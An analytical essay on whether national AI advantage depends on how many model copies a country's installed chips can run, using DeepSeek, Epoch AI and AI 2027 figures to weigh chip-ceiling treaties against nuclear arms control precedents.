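# AI advantage as a matter of numbers: inference compute, model copies and limits on chips

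## Quality, number and the comparison with warheads

Inference compute is the computing capacity that runs finished AI models. The chips a country has installed limit how much its models can do at any one time. Much of the debate about AI rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, is about who has the better model. Another argument is that AI strength also depends partly on how many copies of a model each side can run. If that is right, a treaty that caps AI chips might achieve some of what caps on nuclear weapons achieved between Washington and Moscow.

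### One model, from training to use

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example because DeepSeek published figures for both producing and running it, though the model has long since fallen behind the best systems.

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Chips repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks if every chip ran throughout. Some observers doubt the chip-hour figure. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek needed about an eleventh of the 30.84 million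 chip-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better.

Inference is the computation that runs the finished model on a task. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and copying the file costs almost nothing, but the chips must hold the weights in memory and carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations for every token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, which is somewhat shorter than a word on average. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 are far too large for one H800, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, so DeepSeek spreads them over many chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes one such arrangement: groups of 32 chips take in the user's text, groups of 144 write the reply, and each group works on many requests together. A copy, meaning one running instance of a model working on one task at a time, therefore takes up a share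 of a group of chips for as long as the task lasts, rather than corresponding to a file or a single chip.

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reposts DeepSeek's own account of one day of serving its models, from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on the 28th. DeepSeek-V3 and its sibling R1, which has the same architecture, ran on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each. That is 1,814 chips, slightly fewer than were used to train V3. The two models generated 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each reply. Dividing the day's output by the seconds in a day and then by that speed gives roughly 90,000 replies in progress at once on average, or about 50 per chip. To keep 180,000 going at the same speed with the same software, DeepSeek would have needed about twice as many chips, however many times it copied the weights.

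At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved machines from inference to research and training. The large American developers also use a single fleet of chips for all three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it used about half of its computing that year for inference and the rest for research and training. In 2024 research and training had taken the larger share.

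The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's theoretical peak rate of 8-bit operations per second (FLOP/s) by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 comes out at about 0.66 of an H100 and Nvidia's later GB200 at 2.53. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak rate but slower links between chips. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s therefore count as 2,048 H100-equivalents, a total that doesn't reflect the slower links. The unit suits rough comparisons of national stocks, but it is less reliable for estimating how many model copies a particular stock can run, because that also depends on memory and links.

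A country's installed compute is all the AI chips it has in place and able to run, whatever it uses them for. A ceiling is an agreed maximum on that total.

### Huntington's two kinds of arms race

The terms quality and number come from older writing on weapons. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions, resulting from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A state can build up quantitatively, by expanding the forces it already has, or qualitatively, by replacing them with new and more effective kinds. Most races involve both.

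Huntington's main example of a quantitative race is the one between the French and German armies from 1871 to 1914. Germany added 25,000 men in 1880, citing reforms abroad. France reorganised its army in 1889 and called up a larger share of its young men, and Germany added another 20,000 the next year. Both sides had the same kinds of soldiers. Huntington writes that the main question in a quantitative race is "How much?", while in a qualitative race it is "How soon?"

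The mid-nineteenth-century naval rivalry between Britain and France combined competition in quality with competition in numbers, and it is the more useful case for thinking about AI. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45. France could not close that gap, so it concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. France then moved first on ironclads, and in May 1861 it had fifteen built or being built to Britain's seven. By 1866, though, Britain had nineteen to France's thirteen, and the old ratio of about three to two had returned. Each innovation erased the lead built up in the previous type of ship and started a new competition in numbers, which the side with more shipyards and money went on to win.

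Huntington thought this pattern was general. He argued that superiority in numbers takes effort, resources and time, but "once achieved it is rarely lost", while superiority in quality is always lost, for two reasons. First, separate groups working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after. Second, a new weapon takes years to get from a design to a force large enough to be decisive, which gives the rival time to start its own programme.

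AI weakens the second reason. A developer that finishes a better model can run it on every suitable chip it already has within days, without building anything new. The slow stage, making the chips and building the data centres, comes earlier and limits the scale at which anyone can use a better model. A qualitative lead in AI might therefore bring an advantage much faster than a lead in ironclads did, up to that limit.

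Huntington also observed that the arms agreements that lasted five years or more mostly limited quantities, because governments can control numbers more easily than the course of science. Such agreements push competition into quality, which he welcomed because he believed quantitative races were more likely to end in war. The evidence for that belief is thin, since he had thirteen races to work with and one was still running, but his observation about which limits are feasible does not depend on it.

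### Warheads as the standard case

Talk of counting weapons under a treaty usually refers to US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear agreements. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, class New START, the treaty then in force, as an arms limitation treaty, meaning that it allowed both sides to have the weapons but tried to limit how many. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, some treaties relied on each side watching the other's ready-to-use weapons by satellite, presumably with help from spies. Under others, each side also declared the number, type and location of its limited weapons, and the rival checked the declarations through on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest version of this system.

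Several features of nuclear weapons made this possible. Each weapon is a discrete physical object, and a state cannot turn one into two overnight. The missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them are large. The weapons have no civilian use, so counting them does not expose a country's ordinary commerce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the checks rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate independently against objective standards.

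Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to the attacker's. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that nuclear weapons ended this dependence, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but this does not make invading North Korea any more feasible as long as enough North Korean weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate.

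Let *n* be the number of warheads a state has, *s* the share that would survive a surprise attack and get through any defences, and *T* the number of targets whose loss no rival would accept. Deterrence grows with *s* × *n* until the product reaches *T*, then stops growing. With fifty such targets and a one-in-ten chance for each warhead, the state needs 500. Another 500 would protect it against a better first strike or a better missile defence, but do little else.

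Because of that flat stretch, a warhead ceiling can tolerate some cheating. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness* (2024), his essay series on the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with so many thousands of weapons that a crash programme to build more would not have changed the outcome of a war. At very low numbers, the same cheating could let one side overwhelm the other. He thinks AI is closer to this second case, because a lead of months could be decisive. A ceiling on chips could have the same problem. If every additional copy of a model adds to a country's advantage, with no flat stretch, then even modest cheating would bring some gain wherever the ceiling is set.

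### The claim that quality decides

One objection to any such ceiling is that AI advantage depends on quality, not number. In its strongest form, the objection is that one sufficiently better model could be decisive and copies of it cost nothing, so a treaty would have nothing to count.

Aschenbrenner's historical model is the Gulf War of 1991, in which Iraq roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery and had time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours because of a technological lead that he puts at twenty to thirty years. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's did. He also suggests that the first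 superintelligent systems might suffice "even before being broadly deployed", for example by hacking an enemy's forces into paralysis. If he is right about that, the number of copies would matter little.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) lists what must be true for superintelligence to give one state a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence and adopt its premise only to argue against it, which makes their list more useful than an advocate's would be. The new system must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because other states could keep up with a gradual gain by building their own systems. It must also undermine existing deterrents, nuclear ones in particular. With AI short of superintelligence, they expect that a state might instead gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy,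 whether or not it had developed the best model.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that AI is "fundamentally unverifiable". It argues that nuclear weapons need large enrichment plants and detectable materials, whereas AI is developed in software and anyone with the weights can copy them instantly. On that view, the comparison with warheads fails because inspectors would have no object to inspect.

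Almost no one seems to hold all three propositions. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to require data centres so large that satellites would detect them. Aschenbrenner repeatedly emphasizes quantity. The acceleration he predicts comes from "billions of automated scientists and engineers and technicians" working day and night, and the resulting military from robot factories that produce millions of interceptors and billions of drones. He treats China's capacity to build power plants and data centres as one of the main ways it could become competitive again. His argument doesn't rely on numbers only where he suggests that "perhaps" a few early systems would be enough by themselves.

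### The challenge, and its two parts

Copying a model's weights is easy, but running each copy takes chips. At DeepSeek's rate of about 50 copies per chip, Aschenbrenner's billion scientists would need around 20 million H800s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of a little over 13 million H100s in total by the end of 2025. A future model could need many more or many fewer chips per copy than DeepSeek-V3, so 20 million is not a forecast. But the estimate is enough to show that a country with the best weights in the world and few chips could run far fewer excellent scientists than a country with the same weights and many chips.

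Aschenbrenner, like Katzke and Futerman, thinks that a determined state could steal the weights of a leading model. A successful theft would immediately close the gap in model quality but not the gap in chips. Any advantage the victim kept would then be in number, at least until it trained a better model.

Fearon gives another reason to doubt that a better model could be decisive on its own. He allows that a very capable system might have brilliant ideas for a new weapon, but someone would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small design decisions and integrate the weapon into an actual military. He expects those steps to stay slow. He also doubts that AI will let any state escape nuclear retaliation, the second condition for a decisive advantage. Fearon is a political scientist writing about machines nobody has yet built, and anyone who expects robots to run the factories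 will give his point about implementation less weight. Still, his arguments shift the burden of proof back to those who claim that a handful of copies could be enough.

The reply to the qualitative view makes two claims that need separate support. The first is the empirical claim that a country's advantage over a rival grows with the number of copies it can run. This seems natural to people who think of copies as a workforce, but it could be false if extra copies soon interfere with one another or if quality matters far more than number. The second is the practical claim that governments can limit the chips that copies need, and can count those chips well enough to trust the limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars who see little hope of verifying software turn to chips for this reason. They treat chips much as nuclear treaties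 treat fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb. Chips would then be a proxy, limited by treaty because they can be counted and the thing that matters cannot.

Numbers can be decisive even when states cannot agree on them. The Franco-German arms race centered on the size of the two armies, yet Huntington records that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more. At the League of Nations conferences in the 1920s, delegates could not agree on what to count, because what one state considered armaments another considered instruments of peaceful prosperity. AI chips raise the same problem, since the chips that would run copies of a model for military planning are also used to answer customers and write software.

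The hopeful assessments of AI verification do not quite cover this problem either. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI work, but they call arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inference compute falls under the general case. Baker concludes that, after substantial preparation, verification would be no harder than it was for nuclear treaties, but the rules he has in mind govern the training of models. A cap on all installed compute would cover far more than training runs.

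Even an accurate count of chips might not track the number of model copies running. If new software doubled the number of copies each chip could run, a country at its ceiling would double its copies without installing any chips. It could also move chips from research to inference, the reverse of what DeepSeek did every night. In both cases the empirical claim would be as true as before, but the treaty would limit the number of chips while the number of copies grew.

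A limit can also apply to something that is easy to count but has become less important. The Washington agreement of 1922 limited capital ships, the largest warships, which states could count without much trouble. Huntington attributes part of its success to a feeling, strongest in the United States, that existing battleships were obsolete and that the battleship had passed its peak as the supreme naval weapon. The powers found it easier to agree on a number because they cared less about what it measured. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few early superintelligent systems could be enough, a ceiling on chips high enough to run those few would be a limit of the same kind.

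## How many copies a stock of chips can run

DeepSeek's figure of about 50 copies per chip holds for one model on one kind of chip. For any other model or chip, the count depends on five quantities. Let *N* be the number of chips, *F* the peak number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a chip can perform per second, *u* the share of that peak it achieves in practice, *c* the number of operations the model needs per token, and *r* the number of tokens per second that one copy writes. Then:

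tokens per second = *N* × *F* × *u* ÷ *c*

copies = tokens per second ÷ *r*

Manufacturers publish *F*. The model's design determines *c*, which is roughly twice the number of weights the model uses per token, because each of those weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, use only a small part of their weights for each token. The operator chooses *r*. People start to find a chatbot's replies slow below about 35 tokens per second, while an agent working overnight could run at any speed.

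If an H100 achieves 12% of its peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on a model that needs 300 billion operations per token, it produces about 790 tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second per copy, it can run about 23 copies. Halving the model's size would double that number, as would running each copy at half the speed.

The least certain quantity is *u*, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that is used. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights per token, which requires about 74 billion operations. On the day DeepSeek described, each of its chips wrote about 1,070 tokens per second. That is only 4% of peak arithmetic, not counting the work of reading users' input. Memory limits account for most of the unused 96%.

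### Why memory often sets the limit

A chip keeps a model's weights in memory next to its processing cores and has to move them into the cores to calculate with them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this to a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Each request in the example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

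Reading the input is mostly arithmetic, because the rack moves the weights into the cores once and uses them on all 8,000 tokens together. Writing the reply takes longer, because each new token depends on the one before it and the rack has to move the weights again for every token. The weights total 500 gigabytes, so at 576 terabytes per second each move takes 0.87 milliseconds. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 868 milliseconds, however fast the cores are. The arithmetic for the input and reply together takes about 1.5 milliseconds, so a rack that served one user at a time would leave its cores idle more than 99% of the time.

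Operators get round this by batching. The rack moves the weights once and uses them to write one token for each of many users. Every extra user adds 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic but only about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic, which comes from the model's stored record of that user's text so far. With *B* users, the rack needs 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds for memory and 1.5*B* for arithmetic, which are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, memory takes longer than arithmetic, and adding a user barely slows the others. Above it, extra users slow everyone down without increasing total output.

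Real systems fall short of these figures. Epoch AI estimated from 111 test runs that chips reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth. With that correction, and using a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead for the large one to check, the rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second.

The length of the text each copy works with matters even more. As the text grows, so do the stored record and the computation needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI estimated how much output the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The two right-hand columns below convert those estimates into the number of copies, at 35 tokens per second each, and the number of copies per chip.

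| Input per request | Output, tokens per second | Copies at once | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The same chips run forty times as many copies of the same model on short requests as on long ones. Chat typically involves short requests. A coding agent has to keep a large amount of code and its own earlier steps in context, so it is near the bottom of the table. The last row probably understates the number of copies, because it treats every request as new, while an agent that takes many steps in a row can reuse much of the stored record. Even so, a count of copies means little unless it specifies what they are doing.

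The H100-equivalent measures a chip's arithmetic speed and leaves out its memory bandwidth. In *Compute Forecast* (2025), the computing supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, Romeo Dean expects a specialised chip in 2027 that would count as 100 H100s by arithmetic and 200 by bandwidth. If one country bought chips like that and another bought ordinary ones, they could have equal stocks in H100-equivalents, but the first could run twice as many copies.

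### From tokens to workers

The number of copies does not measure how much work they do. In October 2025 Epoch AI tried to estimate that work for OpenAI, whose main model was then GPT-5, by converting the company's token output into "digital workers", each equal to one person working an eight-hour day.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. At peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic, those would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5 to 30% of that peak, and so estimated around 10^25 operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion weights per token, so that each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives roughly 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a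 day.

A separate calculation started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, at an average of 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for companies that call the model from their own software gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI blended the two results into a median of about 19 trillion. Usage and chips are fairly independent evidence, so the agreement is some reassurance, but the chip-based range is so wide that many usage estimates would have fallen within it.

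The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work, and Epoch AI's two conversions give very different answers.

One estimate compares tokens with human thought. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens per day by that gives 80 million workers. This assumes a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, and there is no particular reason to believe that.

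The other approach compares tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures whether models can complete software tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

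Combining both, Epoch AI put the median size of OpenAI's digital workforce at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The median is close to the middle of the task-based range, which seems right, because that conversion at least starts from work a model has finished. The interval is more informative than the median, since its upper end is about 750 times its lower end. On this evidence, the workforce could have been anywhere from the size of a big company's to roughly the population of the United States.

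The estimate covers only tasks that the model can do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in October 2025, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all. The estimate also doesn't measure how well the model does work unlike METR's software tasks. The right conversion from tokens to human work differs by occupation. For example, GPT-5 could translate a document with far fewer tokens than the human thinking-speed figure implies.

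An older method divides computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, often put at 10^15 operations per second, without counting tokens. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day come to about 1.16 × 10^20 per second, enough for roughly 116,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million digital workers, but 7 million divided by 116,000 is about 60. The gap is smaller still because the brains in this calculation run around the clock, while a digital worker is defined by an eight-hour day. Counted in eight-hour days, 116,000 brains equal about 350,000 workers, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

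The brain-based figure lies just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. It deserves less weight than the task-based one, because nobody knows how many operations per second the brain performs and because it assumes that software gets as much out of each operation as the brain does. GPT-5 could finish debugging that takes a person an hour with 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 operations, fewer than the 3.6 × 10^18 that a brain performing 10^15 operations per second would use.

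Copies and workers are different units that are easy to confuse. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second continuously produces about 3 million tokens a day, which the task-based conversion equates to the output of between 0.4 and 4 people. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 6.3 million such copies busy. That is close to the 7 million workers, but only because 3 million tokens is near the middle of the range for a person's working day. If copies were much faster, or the model used many more tokens per task, the two numbers would no longer be close.

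### Fast copies or many copies

*AI 2027* describes a larger and much faster workforce. Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company will have around 15 million H100-equivalents and will use 6% of them to run AI researchers. He calls his forecast of total chips informed and his forecast of how the company divides them a best guess. In his summary, the 6% runs about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second each. His detailed table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each, or about 260 million tokens per second in total, compared with about 670 million in the summary.

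The figures in the table come to 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the autumn of 2025. The workforce in the scenario is remarkable because Dean expects each token to come from a superintelligent model, and because all of them go to research instead of being spread across hundreds of millions of chats. He also assumes that the model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during the year while becoming far more capable. Without this shrinkage, the same chips would run far fewer copies at that speed.

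An operator with a fixed stock of chips can choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. The reason is the batching described above. If *M* is the memory bandwidth available to one instance of the model, *W* the size of its weights, *k* the size of each copy's stored record and *b* the number of copies that share the weights, then each copy's speed is roughly

*M* ÷ (*W* + *k* × *b*)

Adding copies to a batch slows each one down, but total output rises because more copies share the time spent moving the model's weights, *W*.

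Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 of his 2027 chips and a model with 10 trillion weights, which takes up 5 terabytes at half a byte per weight. In one, every chip holds the whole model and fills the rest of its memory with users' records. Each chip can then run 440 copies, so the thousand chips run 440,000. To write one token for every copy, a chip has to move 16 terabytes at 720 terabytes per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

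At the other extreme, ten chips share one instance of the model and serve only ten copies, so the thousand chips run 1,000 copies. With ten times the bandwidth and almost no records to move, each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second. Copies are 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

By the formula above, even doubling speed from the slow end, from 45 to 90 tokens per second, would cut the copies on each chip from 440 to 120. A stock of chips therefore does much more total work when it runs many slow copies. Fast copies are more useful when a job's steps have to happen in order, because ten slow copies can't start step two until one of them has finished step one. Dean assumes a roughly even preference between speed and number of copies through 2027.

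OpenAI already offers this choice. At its developer conference in September 2026, it announced an "Ultrafast" tier for its model GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event, the tier runs at 300 tokens per second, up to eight times as fast as the standard one, and costs six times as much. If that price is per token, as is usual, an hour of one Ultrafast copy at full speed costs the same as 48 hours of a standard copy. Prices also reflect profit and scarcity, so this ratio doesn't measure how many more chips the faster copy uses. But, like Dean's arithmetic, it suggests that a copy eight times as fast takes the place of many more than eight standard ones.

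Multiplying copies by speed, as people often do with forecasts like this one, hides the output lost by running copies faster. A million copies at 50 times human speed give the same product as 50 million copies at human speed. But on Dean's own model of the hardware, the chips running the million fast copies could usually produce considerably more text by running more copies at a lower speed, until memory filled up.

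### The estimate with 2026 figures

OpenAI's stock of chips has grown since Epoch AI made its original estimate. Epoch AI puts the stock at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. If half of it is used for inference, that is 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in the original calculation. With everything else unchanged, output rises to 34 trillion tokens a day and the median estimate to about 13 million workers.

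Only projections are available for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute during the year, triple the amount for 2025. Because newer chips do more per dollar, the article projects that the company's computing power will grow about fourfold again, to around 7 million H100-equivalents. If half of that went to inference, the same method would give about 140 trillion tokens a day and a median of 51 million workers.

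We can check this against spending. Half of $50 billion is about $68 million a day for inference. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that OpenAI had brought its inference costs below $1 per million tokens, which would buy at least 68 trillion tokens a day. That price probably averages cheap input tokens with expensive output tokens, while the estimate of digital workers counts only output. Kimi K2.6 is a better guide to the cost of output, because its developer charges $4 per million output tokens, which Epoch AI believes is close to cost. At that price, the same budget buys 17 trillion output tokens a day, and fewer after OpenAI pays for input.

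A larger model would reduce the number further. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sold for $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of that price is profit. If so, a million tokens cost $15 to produce, and the inference budget buys about 4.6 trillion tokens a day.

Actual traffic is another check, though published counts usually combine input and output tokens. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter for all providers worldwide, or about 5 billion per second. If requests have eight input tokens for every output token, as in Epoch's standard case, models worldwide were generating about 48 trillion output tokens a day in the spring of 2026.

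The table converts each figure into eight-hour workers at METR's rate of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day.

| Basis | Output tokens a day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 (Epoch AI's original estimate) | 19 trillion | 2.4–24 million |
| OpenAI, chips at the end of 2025 | 34 trillion | 4–43 million |
| OpenAI, projected chips at the end of 2026 | 140 trillion | 17–170 million |
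| OpenAI, 2026 budget at Kimi K2.6's price | 17 trillion | 2–21 million |
| OpenAI, 2026 budget at GPT-5.5's estimated cost | 4.6 trillion | 0.6–6 million |
| All providers, traffic in spring 2026 | 48 trillion | 6–60 million |

The rows based on chips look too high. If OpenAI had been generating 34 trillion tokens a day at the start of the year, that would have been about 70% of the world's output a few months later, when Google alone was handling about a quarter of all tokens. The most likely explanation is that the chip method assumes a model of GPT-5's size throughout, while OpenAI uses much of its new capacity for larger models and longer inputs. The estimates from budget and traffic both suggest that a leading company was running the equivalent of several million workers in 2026, perhaps a few tens of millions, with the lower end more likely for its best model.

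Every row uses METR's token counts for GPT-5, which is now an old model. The table measures volume and not quality, so it doesn't account for newer models' ability to finish tasks that GPT-5 could not finish with any number of tokens.

Volume has kept rising since the spring. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's traffic from outside developers alone reached nearly 32 billion tokens per minute in October, up 40% in three months. With the same ratio of input to output, that would be enough for about 1.7 million copies writing at once at 35 tokens per second. With 25 input tokens for each output token, which Epoch AI considers typical of coding agents, it would be enough for 0.6 million.

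Estimates for one company are also a poor guide to how many copies a country could run. OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that the five American developers with the most computing power together used less than half. The rest were used to recommend videos, place advertisements, generate images and run smaller models for thousands of firms. A government that directed all the chips on its territory to one model could run several times as many copies as the country's leading company. Not every chip would be suitable, though, and the government would have to shut down much of the country's digital economy.

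A country can run models only on chips that have been installed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that data centres had only 12 million to 16 million in operation, because installation takes three to six months. At current growth rates, that delay is long enough to affect any count of installed compute.

### More thinking per task

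The formulas so far assume a fixed number of tokens per task. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly improved results by letting a model reason at length before it answers, which multiplies the tokens it writes. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that this reduces the number of copies a given stock of chips can run.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run "millions" of copies of it. A model with less training might match the ability of one that answers directly by using 100 times as much inference on each task. Ord argues that the same chips could then run only 1% as many copies, so the developer could take on only 1% as many tasks at once.

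A hundredfold increase in tokens per task would reduce Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers to 70,000. The stock of chips would be the same and the model no less capable, but each task would take more compute.

In a footnote, Ord suggests it may be better to think of the copies as slower, not fewer. This is more exact if a copy means one instance working on one task. The chips still generate the same number of tokens per second, so they can run the same number of copies, but each takes 100 times as long to finish. To get answers as quickly as before, the operator has to run 100 streams of reasoning on each task, where the task allows it, and can then attempt only 1% as many tasks at a time. The chips do the same amount of work per day either way.

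Ord concludes that stolen weights are worth somewhat less if the model depends on long reasoning, because the thief has to pay for that reasoning on every task. A thief who steals a model that answers directly can put it to wide use on a modest stock of chips. Ord makes an exception for a thief with only a few tasks in mind, such as getting help with a chemical or biological weapon, since even a hundredfold cost hardly matters to someone who needs the answer once.

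His argument is strongest if the gains from training have levelled off and developers have to rely on inference for further progress. He presents this as one possible future. In another he considers, developers use long reasoning to produce training data for a new model, which then gives similar answers directly. Most of the extra computation then happens before release, and the number of copies recovers. Extra reasoning also stops helping after a while, so nobody would use a hundred times the compute on every task. It helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and an operator might use as much compute on one hard proof as on 1,000 routine questions.

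## How much more work a larger number of copies does

Suppose a company has 10,000 support tickets waiting and each copy of a model resolves four an hour. A hundred copies clear the queue in 25 hours, and two hundred clear it in half that time, because no copy depends on another's work. The same is true of reviewing unrelated pieces of code. On separable work like this, output grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies until the work runs out. The value of that output grows more slowly, since a sensible company handles the most urgent tickets first.

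Searching software for security flaws can be split almost entirely into parts that copies can work on separately. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two ways of doing this with agents, which are copies that work through a job in many steps and use tools such as a command line. In the first, researchers assigned each of several independent agents running Claude Mythos Preview a part of the code to search. Together the agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. In the second, 45 agents had the same prompt and a shared forum, and could choose where to look in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens.

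Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token on the core code, where the independent agents had to look. The cooperating agents found about ten flaws per million tokens overall, against three for the independent agents, but roughly half of the cooperating agents' 266 flaws lay outside that code. The 45 agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run, so within that range doubling the tokens roughly doubled the number of flaws found. The rate must fall eventually, because 15 projects contain a finite number of flaws.

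Most other work responds less well to extra copies, even when no opponent is interfering with it.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

Many copies can attempt the same problem. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

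If each independent attempt has a probability *p* = 5% of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 99%. The first attempt adds five percentage points to that chance and the hundredth adds 0.03, so the operator should have moved the copies to another problem by then.

Large numbers of copies are more useful on harder problems. If each copy has a small probability *p* of solving a problem, 1/*p* independent copies have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A thousand copies therefore have about that chance on a problem that a single copy solves once in a thousand attempts. If *p* is zero, no number of copies helps, and whether it is zero depends on how capable the model is. The operator often can't tell whether *p* is zero or just very small, because even if it were one in ten thousand, a thousand attempts would all fail about 90% of the time.

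Repeated attempts also help little without a way to pick out the one that succeeded, a requirement noted in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). *AgentFugue* (2026) ran one to eight copies of the same Chinese model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 100 questions that required long web searches. The copies shared notes, and the system kept the answer with the highest stated confidence. Sharing notes made each copy more accurate, up to about five copies. But the system sometimes failed to choose the right answer even when one of the copies had found it.

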